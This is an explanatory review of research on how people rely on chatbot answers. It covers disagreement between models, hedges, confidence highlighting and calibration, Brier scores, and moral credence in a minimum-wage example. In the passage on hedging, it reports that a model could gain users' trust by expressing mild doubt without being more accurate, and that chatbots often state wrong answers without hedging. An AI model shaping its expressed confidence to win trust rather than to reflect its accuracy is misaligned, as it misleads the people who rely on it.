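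Seeing more answers doesn't necessarily make people more critical. In Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, 19 people at a university rated their trust in GPT-4 after seeing one answer to a question and after seeing ten at once. Their ratings did not differ significantly. Several participants treated similarity among the ten answers as a sign of accuracy, although Ding's analysis of GPT-4.1 found that a model can repeat a wrong answer very consistently. One participant thought the differing answers showed how much the model knew.

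Contradictions within a single answer gave the most encouraging result. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers. An AI called Theta answered half of them correctly. The researchers had prepared its replies with GPT-4o in July and August 2024. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. For example, one included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half.

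Participants followed wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent, 69.7% when it contradicted itself, and 73% when there was no explanation. The contradiction therefore roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of explaining, but participants still accepted most wrong answers even when the explanation refuted them.

The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. None of Theta's right answers contained a contradiction, so the study can't show whether people would also have rejected right answers that had one.

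### Why people reacted differently

| Study | What conflicted | Did a conflict signal an error? | Effect of seeing the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Two assessments from one model, shown with its overall verdict | No, the verdict was right 75% of the time either way | Almost none |
| Reingold and colleagues | Two classifiers | Unknown to users, who saw only conflicts | Fewer wrong verdicts followed, accuracy about the same |
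| Lee and colleagues | Three passages from one chatbot | No, the majority was right in half the groups either way | Less switching to both right and wrong answers |
| Kim and colleagues | Statements within one answer | Yes, contradictions appeared only in wrong answers | Fewer wrong answers followed |

How strongly people reacted to a conflict did not depend on how informative it was. Conflict was equally uninformative in the car experiment and the Nobel laureate experiment, but only the readers of the passages became more cautious. This makes sense, because participants in both studies could not tell how often a conflict coincided with an error.

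A more likely reason is that the car buyers also received an overall verdict. They may have assumed that the AI had already weighed the photographs against the specifications, leaving them nothing to resolve. Lee's readers had no such verdict and had to choose between the United Kingdom and Germany themselves. No study here compares the same conflict with and without an overall answer, so this remains a guess. The synthesiser in Perplexity's Model Council also gives an overall answer, so the product's users may resemble the car buyers more than Lee's readers.

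It also seems to matter whether the objection comes from a separate source. Another group in the hotel experiment saw words for and against the verdict, all from the main classifier. This group followed significantly more wrong verdicts than people who saw opposing evidence attributed to another model. Both groups saw a similar amount of information, so having more to read does not fully explain the effect of dissent. The photo and specification assessments were also parts of one system, and users may have seen their conflict as an internal detail.

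People's reactions to disagreement are useful only if they can check who is right. Readers can divide 213 by 430, but they can't confirm that a hotel review is fake from its highlighted words, or count Nobel prizes from two paragraphs about British and German universities. When people can't check, they can only raise or lower their trust in all of the AI's answers.

Kim and colleagues found further support for this in the same experiment. When Theta gave no explanation, adding links to sources raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%. Few of the displays discussed so far have improved both figures. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of those chatbots cite. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one.

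### Showing the parts only when they conflict

Mishra and colleagues propose three changes to such displays but have tested none of them. The simplest is to show the separate assessments only when they conflict, so that agreement can't reassure anyone. By their figures, when the assessments agree, people would still reject 37.5% of wrong verdicts, compared with 25% under the full display. But they would also follow fewer right verdicts, and their accuracy on those cases would be almost 4 points lower. The proposal makes sense if catching errors matters more than overall accuracy, or if the AI is less accurate than its users.

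Conflicting opinions can also mislead users. In the second-opinion experiments by Lu and colleagues, a main reason the extra opinions didn't improve accuracy was that they often contradicted the AI when it was right. A display that appears only when opinions conflict would keep all of these misleading objections and remove only the agreement.

Regular users would also learn that separate answers appear whenever the models conflict, so they would take a single answer on its own to mean that the models agree. That would reassure them again, but they would have no separate answers to examine. A designer could avoid this by keeping the separate answers behind a button that looks the same whether or not the models agree.

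### Saying what a conflict means for reliability

Another proposal is to tell users how much less reliable the AI is when its assessments conflict. This addresses the car buyers' problem, because they did not know how much a conflict should lower their trust in the AI. It works only if conflicts predict errors, which someone has to measure for the kind of question being asked.

Even an accurate warning may not change what a user should do. Suppose that a voter answers yes-or-no questions about election law correctly with probability $h$, that an AI does so with probability $a$, and that their errors are independent. When they give different answers, the AI is the one that is right with probability

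$$\frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h)+h(1-a)},$$

which is above one half whenever $a$ is greater than $h$. If the voter is right 60% of the time and the AI 90%, the AI wins 86% of their disagreements. If a conflict between the AI's sources means that it is right only 70% of the time, it still wins 61%. The voter should be much less confident but should keep following the AI, unless there is time to check. The warning should reverse the decision only when the AI's accuracy falls below the voter's own.

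A good message would give the past accuracy of similar answers, for example "when these sources conflict, answers like this one have been right 70% of the time". A warning symbol alone could lead people to reject advice that is still better than their own judgement.

Knowing when an AI tends to fail may not be enough either, because someone who correctly doubts an answer still needs a way to find a better one. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught people the kinds of questions a model often got wrong. They found that this helped people anticipate the model's errors, but they found no gain in the accuracy of the people and the model working together.

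### Explaining the conflict itself

The third proposal is to explain why the assessments differ. Half of the participants in the car experiment received explanations, but these could not have helped them resolve a conflict between the assessments. The researchers kept mileage and age out of the photo explanations, scratches and paint out of the specification explanations, and any language that would reveal a disagreement out of the overall explanation. A buyer might have read that the car looked well kept and that its mileage was high for the price, but not which mattered more.

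*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites the hotel study as evidence that explaining each model's side can increase overreliance compared with a bare notice of disagreement. The hotel study can't support this, because none of its groups saw a bare notice.

Studies in which AIs argue opposite sides come closer to testing the proposal, and some use contested claims. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), 80 crowd workers checked factual claims. Reading a model's arguments for and against a claim reduced overreliance compared with reading one explanation, but was not significantly better than using a search engine.

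*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested disputed claims about COVID-19 on people with strong prior beliefs. Two AI advisers arguing opposite sides improved people's accuracy by 10% more than a single adviser did, a better result than most displays of disagreement have achieved. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptics, who began with more of the mistaken views.

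*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) offers a possible reason. It also found that people benefited from debates about factual claims, but it suggests that debate works best when it supplies information people lack, and less well when they have to revise a belief they already hold. Participants who were less confident beforehand gained more, though the difference was not significant. Committed partisans are usually confident, so they may gain less.

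A debate also doesn't quite explain a conflict. The researchers assign the sides, so both are represented even when the evidence is lopsided, and each AI argues for its conclusion without having to say where it disagrees with the other. A more specific and useful explanation might say that one model relied on a study comparing states with and without a voter identification law, while the other relied on a study that followed the same states before and after they passed one. The reader could then look up both studies, or at least ask which comparison is fairer.

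The same approach works when the models disagree about whether a state should pass the law. No reliability figure exists for that question, and showing the answers only when they conflict would not help anyone choose between them. But voters could be told in a sentence that both models predict a small fall in turnout and disagree about whether preventing fraud justifies it. Voters can't settle that disagreement by checking a source, but they can decide which side they agree with.

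## Chatbots that say they are unsure

A chatbot can express doubt without a second model to contradict it. The simplest way is a *hedge*, a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" at the start of an answer. Hedges cost a developer almost nothing and reach people who would never pay to compare three models. But they can make people doubt answers that are right, and a model's hedges may not match how likely it is to be wrong.

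### The "I'm not sure" experiment

Kim, Liao and colleagues ran an early test of hedges in September 2023, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024). They asked 404 American crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people can't answer unaided, and let them use any resource, including web searches.

One group had no AI, and the others saw eight answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and attributed to a fictional "AI system A". Four of the answers were right. One group saw no hedged answers. For two others, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

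| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% |
| AI with "It's not clear" on half | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure" on half | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | – | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges lowered agreement and confidence and raised accuracy, all by statistically significant amounts. The impersonal hedges changed each measure in the same direction, but not significantly. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on any of these measures, so the results are only weak evidence that first-person wording works better. The groups did differ in how willing people were to use the system again, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 with "I'm not sure" and 3.36 with "It's not clear". A company may therefore have a commercial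 reason to prefer the impersonal wording, even if it has less effect on agreement, confidence and accuracy.

People without the AI were the most accurate and the fastest. The AI was wrong half the time, so this result would probably not hold for a better one.

### Why random hedges helped

A hedge placed at random can't indicate that an answer is wrong. Participants still seem to have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, according to an exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues that looked at the two separately. The last column gives the gap between the two shares.

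| Answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 |
| "It's not clear" group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 |
| "It's not clear" group, hedged answer | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 |
| "I'm not sure" group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 |
| "I'm not sure" group, hedged answer | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 |
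| No AI (reached the same answer alone) | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 |

The most likely explanation is that hedges prompted people to check the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Among people without the AI, the figure was 93%, and their own research led them to the AI's right answers much more often than to its wrong ones. The hedges seem to have led people to use some of the judgement they set aside when given a fluent answer. In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw a dissenting model also fell back on their own judgement, but they had nothing to look up and became no more accurate.

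Participants still overrelied considerably on the chatbot. They accepted 48% of the wrong answers that began with "I'm not sure", while people working alone gave those same wrong answers 35% of the time.

The two wordings may also have worked differently. People who saw "I'm not sure" on some answers were also more careful with wrong answers that had no hedge. "It's not clear" affected only the answers that included it, and people scored almost 12 points lower when those answers were right. These estimates come from separate statistical models and only four questions of each kind, so small differences between rows mean little.

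The AI's low accuracy also made hedging look more useful than it would be today. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and people follow its right and wrong answers at the rates in the table. Their accuracy would be 83% if the AI never hedged, 85.5% if it hedged every answer with "I'm not sure", and 79.6% if it hedged every answer with "It's not clear". If they accepted every answer, their accuracy would be 90%.

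Participants also explained why they thought the AI was unsure. In the impersonal group, 51.5% blamed conflicting or unreliable information or a hard question, compared with 41.3% in the first-person group. Only 7.4% of the impersonal group blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 20.7% of the first-person group. In a political answer, "It's not clear whether identification laws lower turnout" reads as a report on the research, even if researchers agree and the model lacks their results. "I'm not sure" doesn't describe the state of the research, so it is the safer wording for a fact that experts consider settled.

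### Later experiments

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), the closest follow-up, tested scores and colours instead of hedges. In it, 192 Americans with university degrees answered eight questions from the same medical collection, using an AI that was again right on four. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain.

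None of the three displays significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7%. The red shading made people follow the AI more: they accepted 88.6% of right answers and 57.3% of wrong ones, compared with 82.7% and 51.7% without it. Both acceptance rates rose by about 6 points, so the gap between them stayed at about 31 points. People who saw the diagram clicked on sources less often (32% of the time, compared with 56%) and did fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability from the display itself. If so, the diagram replaced the checking that seems to have made hedges useful.

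The shading and scores may have failed because they were often wrong. The researchers did not select answers for the quality of their scores, because they wanted to reproduce the overconfidence of current models. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that the placement of hedges matters. In one condition, the researchers put hedges on all 36 of the AI's wrong turns and on none of its right ones. People's acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the right ones barely changed (79% to 74%).

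In another condition, the system hedged according to its own measure of uncertainty, and 69% of its hedges were on real errors. Acceptance of those errors fell from 57% to 41%. Acceptance of correct turns that it wrongly hedged fell from 87% to 49%, and acceptance of errors it did not hedge rose from 56% to 62%. These differences were not statistically significant, but they suggest that people reject good advice when it is wrongly hedged and may take the absence of a hedge as reassurance.

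A mild hedge might even increase trust. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) mentions research by Xu and colleagues in which trust rose when a model expressed medium uncertainty. People may find a speaker who admits some doubt more credible, so a model could gain trust by hedging without being any more accurate.

### Red and green numbers in AI search

Highlighting worked much better in an experiment on shopping. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 120 American crowd workers to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length, and participants looked up the measurements with a search tool built on GPT-3. Some saw plain text, some saw uncertain numbers in red, and some saw uncertain numbers in red and the rest in green. A number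 was red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less when generating it.

Everyone did well on the first two pairs, where the tool was reliable. On the third, it often gave wrong measurements, which appeared in red for people who had colour coding. The right car was chosen by 26% of people with plain text, 53% of those who saw red numbers and 58% of those who saw both colours.

The highlighting seems to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, because their extra caution fell mostly on the wrong answers. Among participants who saw highlighting and began by asking for a full comparison of the two cars, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question on the second pair, where the numbers were right, compared with 15 of 31 on the third, where the answer was wrong. With plain text, only 2 of 19 followed up on either pair. Ratings of the tool's reliability did not differ significantly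 between the groups, so there was no sign that highlighting reduced trust in general.

The researchers had made success fairly easy, however, by giving the model correct measurements for every query except the first one on the third pair. Red therefore usually marked a real error, and anyone who asked again got the right number. A chatbot that has learned a false figure about voter fraud may produce it with high probability every time. The figure would then be green, and asking again would seem to confirm it.

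### Three interventions compared

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of curbing reliance on AI advice in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had randomly made good or bad, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. The other three groups saw it with a disclaimer telling them to verify the information, with uncertain words in red or pink, or with the final answer removed so that they had to work it out from the reasoning.

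On the logic questions, highlighting and hidden answers both helped people resist bad advice, but people also tended to follow good advice less often. Only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance, by reducing both overreliance and underreliance. On the jar task, none of the three improved appropriate reliance. None significantly changed accuracy on either task.

The disclaimer's success is surprising because it was identical on every answer. Like the random hedges, it gave people no information about which answers were wrong, so any benefit had to come from people thinking harder. The result may also be due to chance, since its p-value was 0.04 and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. Three interventions on two tasks make six comparisons. If no intervention had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would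 still be about one in four. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a permanent disclaimer over time.

Their main measure also has a weakness. It divides the share of good advice that people follow by the share of bad advice they follow, so a general fall in trust can look like better discrimination. Someone who follows 80% of good advice and 60% of bad advice scores 1.33. If that person becomes warier of all advice and follows 50% and 30%, the score rises to 1.67, although the gap is still 20 points. A general fall in trust doesn't explain the disclaimer's result, because people with the disclaimer followed more good advice and less bad advice.

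Highlighting doubled accuracy in the car search. On the medical questions, it increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, and on the logic questions, it mainly made people more reluctant to follow advice. In the car search, the highlighted numbers decided the answer, and people could check them in seconds. The logic questions offered nothing to look up, and a red word in an argument doesn't show a reader what is wrong with it. A political display would probably work best if it highlighted specific claims that a reader can check, such as a turnout figure or the date of a law, with the source next to each.

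### Where a model's confidence comes from

Villavicencio and colleagues describe three common ways to obtain a confidence score. The easiest is to ask the model for one. The model produces a figure such as "80%" as it produces all its text, by predicting what would be suitable, so the figure may not match how often the model is right. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of research on confidence expressed in words, reports that language models are often overconfident. If the model answers with a word like "likely" instead, the word needs an agreed meaning, such as the one climate scientists have given it.

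A second method uses the probabilities that a model calculates as it writes. A model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a word made of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the red shading in the medical experiment showed an uncertainty of

$$u = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

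A word with two tokens, at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, gets an uncertainty of 40%.

These probabilities partly measure uncertainty about wording. If a model is equally likely to write that a law "lowers", "reduces" or "cuts" turnout, each verb has a low probability even if the model is certain to write that turnout falls. Numbers have fewer synonyms, which may be another reason highlighting worked in the car search. Spatharioti and colleagues cite earlier research in which highlighting helped programmers more when it marked code that someone was likely to edit than when it was based on these probabilities.

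The third method is to ask the same question repeatedly and see how often the answers agree. If nine out of ten answers give the effect on turnout as zero, the score is 90%. A person or, more often, another model has to group the answers that mean the same thing. Ding's analysis of GPT-4.1 showed that a model can repeat a mistake very consistently. All three methods need a record of how often answers with a given score have been right.

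### Hedges that chatbots produce on their own

Most people never see a chatbot's confidence score, only the hedges it writes, and recent evidence suggests that these are a poor guide to accuracy. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five openly available models in May 2026, without asking them to state their confidence. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40% of the time, so the hedges carried some information. But a reader who assumed that unhedged answers were correct would often have been misled.

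The researchers also asked each question with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the complete questions. Yet they did not hedge their wrong answers significantly more often. Many political questions also lack a detail, such as which country or state the person lives in.

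The error rates don't apply to leading chatbots because Sadi and colleagues chose many questions about common misconceptions and specialist subjects, and ran the models without web search and with little or no reasoning. The leading commercial models may not hedge as badly.

Chatbots can also express doubt by declining to answer. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, runs an annual audit that asks chatbots about false claims in the news. The chatbots it tested sometimes declined to answer in 2024, but in 2025 they answered every question and were wrong 35% of the time.

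### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun testing chatbots on questions a citizen might ask. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, fact checkers and data scientists asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. The team assessed the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, ranging from simple facts to contested topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* gives the number of models as five. If each model answered all 22 questions every day, they would have given about 7,700 answers in total.

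Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* scored answers on five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether a model communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limitations. Consistency means giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded.

The results were mixed. Models answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive topics. They did better than in an earlier trial the same year, in which the charity found dozens of major errors when models assessed false claims, but that trial was a different kind of test. Elsewhere, Full Fact has documented mistakes such as Grok identifying footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. That task requires a model to interpret new images instead of recalling a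 rule.

The recurring problems in the daily test were omissions. Some models presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. Models made a similar mistake on the questions with a missing detail, which they answered as if nothing were missing. Full Fact also reports that models were clearly inconsistent in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested 11 models on questions that British citizens might ask about public services, and it also describes them as inconsistent and hard to rely on.

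A handful of failures is no reason to think that chatbots' answers about most civic facts change from one day to the next. But someone who asks once, on a day when the chatbot is wrong, can't know that the answer will be different tomorrow. A confidence score based on repeated answers might miss the problem too, because a system would normally collect all ten answers within a minute, and all ten could agree on one answer on Sunday and a different one on Monday.

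A display could deal with this by keeping dated answers to common questions and showing the user when the latest one differs from last week's. It would also have to show the reason for the difference, since an answer about voter identification should change on the day the law changes.

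## A minimum-wage question and the limits of calibration

A confidence score needs a record of past answers, and some political questions can never produce one. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whether Congress should raise the federal minimum wage to $17 an hour, and the chatbot answers that it is 70% sure Congress should. That answer depends on forecasts, such as how many people would lose their jobs. It also depends on definitions, such as who counts as poor, and on how much one person's lost job matters compared with another person's pay rise.

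The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. The Raise the Wage Act of 2025 would raise it to $17 by 2030. A Senate bill from June 2026 would raise it to $25 by 2032, according to News 12's *$25 an hour?* (2026).

### Forecasts of jobs, pay and poverty

The non-partisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the effects of bills for Congress. CBO's *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023), which seems to be its latest full report on the minimum wage, covers an earlier bill that would have raised the wage to $17 by July 2029.

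| Effect of a $17 minimum | CBO's estimate |
|---|---|
| Workers who would otherwise earn less than the new minimum, 2029 | 8.9 million |
| Workers slightly above it, many of whom would also get a rise, 2029 | 9.7 million |
| Fall in employment, 2029 (average estimate) | 0.7 million |
| Fall in employment, 2029 (median estimate) | 0.5 million |
| Fall in the number of people in poverty, 2029 | 0.4 million |
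| Extra pay for people working at higher wages, 2024–2033 | $238 billion |
| Pay lost through reduced employment, 2024–2033 | $86 billion |

CBO ran 1,000 simulations, each with a different combination of future wage growth and employers' response to higher wages. The average job loss exceeds the median because very large losses are possible. CBO estimates a one-third chance that employment would fall by up to 0.5 million and a one-third chance that it would fall by between 0.5 million and 1.4 million. The remaining third covers larger losses and any increase in employment. Since the median is a loss of 0.5 million, the chance of an increase must be about one in six. A chatbot that gave only the average would leave out the possibility of an increase.

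The forecast has also changed over time. In July 2019, CBO's *The Effects on Employment and Family Income* gave a median loss of 1.3 million jobs for a $15 minimum in 2025, with a likely range from about zero to 3.7 million. The two reports cover different wages and years, so their figures are not directly comparable. But CBO also reviewed newer research and lowered its median estimate of how much a 10% rise in affected workers' wages cuts their employment, from 2.5% to 2%.

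The 2023 figures are also becoming outdated, because CBO assumed that the bill would become law in April 2024. Wages grow over time, so a $17 minimum that starts later should have smaller effects, as CBO explains about updates to its interactive tool, *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*. The tool lets users choose a minimum wage from $12 to $17, but not the $25 that some senators want.

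### What counts as a lost job, or as poverty

CBO's figure of 0.7 million counts "jobless" people, including those who have stopped looking for work. By 2029, half of them would have left the labour force and would not appear in the unemployment rate. The figure is a weekly average, so the people it counts can change from week to week. CBO describes two extremes that could produce it. A small group could be out of work indefinitely and never benefit from the higher wage, or a large group could move in and out of work and earn more during the weeks they had a job. A voter might reasonably find the first much worse.

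CBO's poverty estimate has a similar problem because it uses the Census Bureau's official definition, which counts only cash income before tax. CBO also expects federal spending on food aid to fall by about $6 billion over ten years as families' incomes rise. A definition that included food aid would therefore show smaller gains for some families who cross the official poverty line.

Even "affected" has more than one meaning. In *The impact of the Raise the Wage Act of 2025*, Zipperer (2025) estimates that a $17 minimum would affect 22.2 million workers. CBO's two groups add up to 18.6 million, but some of the first group would lose their jobs and some of the second would get no pay rise. The bills and methods also differ, so the definition may explain only part of the gap. Zipperer works for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for a higher minimum. In *The new Congress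 can't tackle affordability without raising the minimum wage*, published in November 2026, the institute urged the incoming Congress to raise it.

A confidence score doesn't help resolve a dispute of this kind. If two models give 19 million and 22 million, showing the definition behind each figure would help users more than showing the chance that either is right.

### Scoring forecasts with the Brier score

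Forecasters have had a standard way to score probabilities since 1950, when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed one for the US Weather Bureau. For yes-or-no questions, people now usually use half of his original score. If $p_i$ is the stated probability of an event and $x_i$ is 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, the Brier score over $n$ forecasts is

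$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2.$$

A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means being certain and wrong every time. In an invented example, five states raise their minimum wages, and two chatbots forecast whether official figures will show fewer restaurant jobs a year later.

| State | Did jobs fall? | Cautious chatbot | Squared error | Certain chatbot | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
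| A | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 100% | 0 |
| B | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 0% | 1 |
| C | No | 30% | 0.09 | 0% | 0 |
| D | No | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0 |
| E | No | 10% | 0.01 | 0% | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.118 | | 0.200 |

Both chatbots favored the wrong outcome in State B, but the cautious one scores better because it gave that outcome a lower probability. A third chatbot that said 40% for every state would be perfectly calibrated, because 40% is the overall frequency, but it would score a weak 0.24. Brier made the same point about rain. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19 on his original scale, while a forecaster who gave the true overall frequency every day would have scored 0.42.

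The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability $p$ but states $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

which is lowest when $q$ equals $p$. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% expects a score of 0.21. Rounding up to 100% raises it to 0.30, and retreating to 50% raises it to 0.25. Forecasters still misjudge their own knowledge, of course. In a set of 85 rain forecasts that Brier examined, it rained only half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more.

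Nobody can score CBO's forecast in this way. Congress did not pass the bill, so there is no outcome. Even if it had passed, nobody could have observed the difference CBO forecast, because CBO compares employment under the law with employment without it, and only one of these would have happened. Economists could estimate the difference, but they would probably disagree, as they do about past minimum-wage increases.

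A developer could check a chatbot's "70% sure that jobs would fall" only indirectly, by testing the chatbot on hundreds of similar questions that do get published answers, like the one about restaurant jobs. The developer would then have to assume that good calibration on state wages carries over to a federal minimum more than twice the present one. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised subjects, and that users may trust a precise number too much even when calibration is good on average.

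### Why "should" has no outcome

"70% sure that the wage should rise" has no such record. If Congress passed the law and every economist agreed that it resulted in 0.6 million fewer jobs and 0.5 million fewer people in poverty, voters could still disagree about whether it was worth it. The formula has a $p$ of 0.7, but these figures don't determine whether $x$ should be 1 or 0.

Readers of CBO's 2023 report disagreed in this way. *Raise the Wage Act Will Lift 400,000 People Out of Poverty* (2023), a press release from the Democrats on the House Committee on Education and the Workforce, quoted Representative Bobby Scott as saying that the benefits for workers "far outweigh the potential costs". SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, put the job losses in its headline. Both used the same estimates, and neither headline contradicts them, so a perfectly calibrated forecast would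 not have brought the two closer together.

For this reason, the study of self-reported confidence leaves subjective advice out of its tests of factual accuracy, or at least makes no claim about such advice. A chatbot can still produce a percentage when asked, and that percentage could mean at least four things.

### Confidence in a moral claim

People can know the facts and still be unsure what to do. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of a government that knows everything a carbon tax would do but does not know how to weigh people living now against people in the future. The book represents this doubt by assigning each of several moral views a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. On this reading, the chatbot gives a credence of 0.7 to views on which Congress ought to raise the minimum wage.

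Such a number would not settle what Congress should do, even if everybody accepted it. The approach that MacAskill and colleagues defend by default multiplies each credence by how strongly the view favours or opposes an option, then adds up the results. Suppose that the 70% belongs to a view on which a rise is mildly good (+1) and the other 30% to a view on which pricing people out of work is a serious wrong (−4). The total is

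$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-4) = -0.5,$$

so a person who is 70% sure that the wage should rise has reason to oppose it. This particular sum also requires a common scale for the two views, which is often the hardest part to defend.

The main objection is that nobody can say whether 0.7 is the right credence. MacAskill and colleagues largely set aside the question of which credences people should have. Some philosophers, called *non-cognitivists*, object to assigning credences to moral judgements at all, because they think these judgements express something like desires instead of beliefs, and a desire isn't 70% likely to be true. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people plainly can be more or less certain about moral matters, and that non-cognitivists find this surprisingly hard to explain. A chatbot's percentage may express neither a belief nor a desire, since it may only imitate how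 people talk about confidence.

Moral realists have a stronger reply. They hold that "Congress should raise the wage" is true or false whatever anyone thinks, so a credence in it makes as much sense as a credence in a claim about jobs. The argument about scoring doesn't refute them, because a claim can be true even if no one can check it. But we can't compute a Brier score for a credence without checking whether the claim is true.

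A realist could propose scoring chatbots on moral questions that people regard as settled, such as whether slavery was wrong. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) would allow this, because it counts an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. But the minimum wage is not settled in either sense, so a good score on slavery would be weak evidence about a chatbot's answers on the minimum wage. The answer key would also record a consensus, which a realist distinguishes from moral truth.

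Realists are right, though, that the lack of a score is no reason to stop arguing. *A Summary Critique of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (VirtualSalt, 2021) quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam's complaint that people say "that's a value judgment" to avoid examining their convictions. A designer can also test moral confidence for consistency. If a chatbot is 70% sure that the wage should rise and, when the question is reversed, 60% sure that it should not, at least one number is wrong under any theory of ethics.

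### The share of citizens who agree

The 70% might instead be a prediction that seven in ten citizens would favour the rise. Sorensen and colleagues call a model *distributionally pluralistic* if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, and describe such a model as "well-calibrated" to that population. A poll can test this kind of calibration. If a good poll found 62% in favour, the prediction would be off by 8 percentage points.

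This reading can also arise by accident. When a system measures confidence by asking the same question repeatedly, a model that matched public opinion perfectly would recommend the rise in 70% of its replies. A user who read "70% confident" would then mistake a measure of public opinion for a judgment on the merits. In practice, the replies are unlikely to match public opinion closely, because Sorensen and colleagues found signs that the usual training to make models helpful and safe makes them reflect the spread of human opinion less well.

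The obvious objection is that a majority can be wrong. If the minimum wage is a bad idea at 70% support, it is still a bad idea at 80%. The percentage also has to refer to a specific population, because support may differ among all American adults, people earning under $17 an hour and owners of small restaurants. Sorensen and colleagues ask what the target population should be for a general chatbot but don't settle the question. For a question about a federal law, adult citizens are a defensible choice, as long as the display states that they are the population.

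### The range of reasonable positions

A chatbot might also set out every reasonable answer to a question and leave out unreasonable ones. Sorensen and colleagues call this *Overton pluralism*, after the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. They define an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it.

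*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to cover the range of views. An earlier system instead combined answers from several models, each tuned to a different community, and needed another model to summarise them, much like the synthesiser in a multi-model display.

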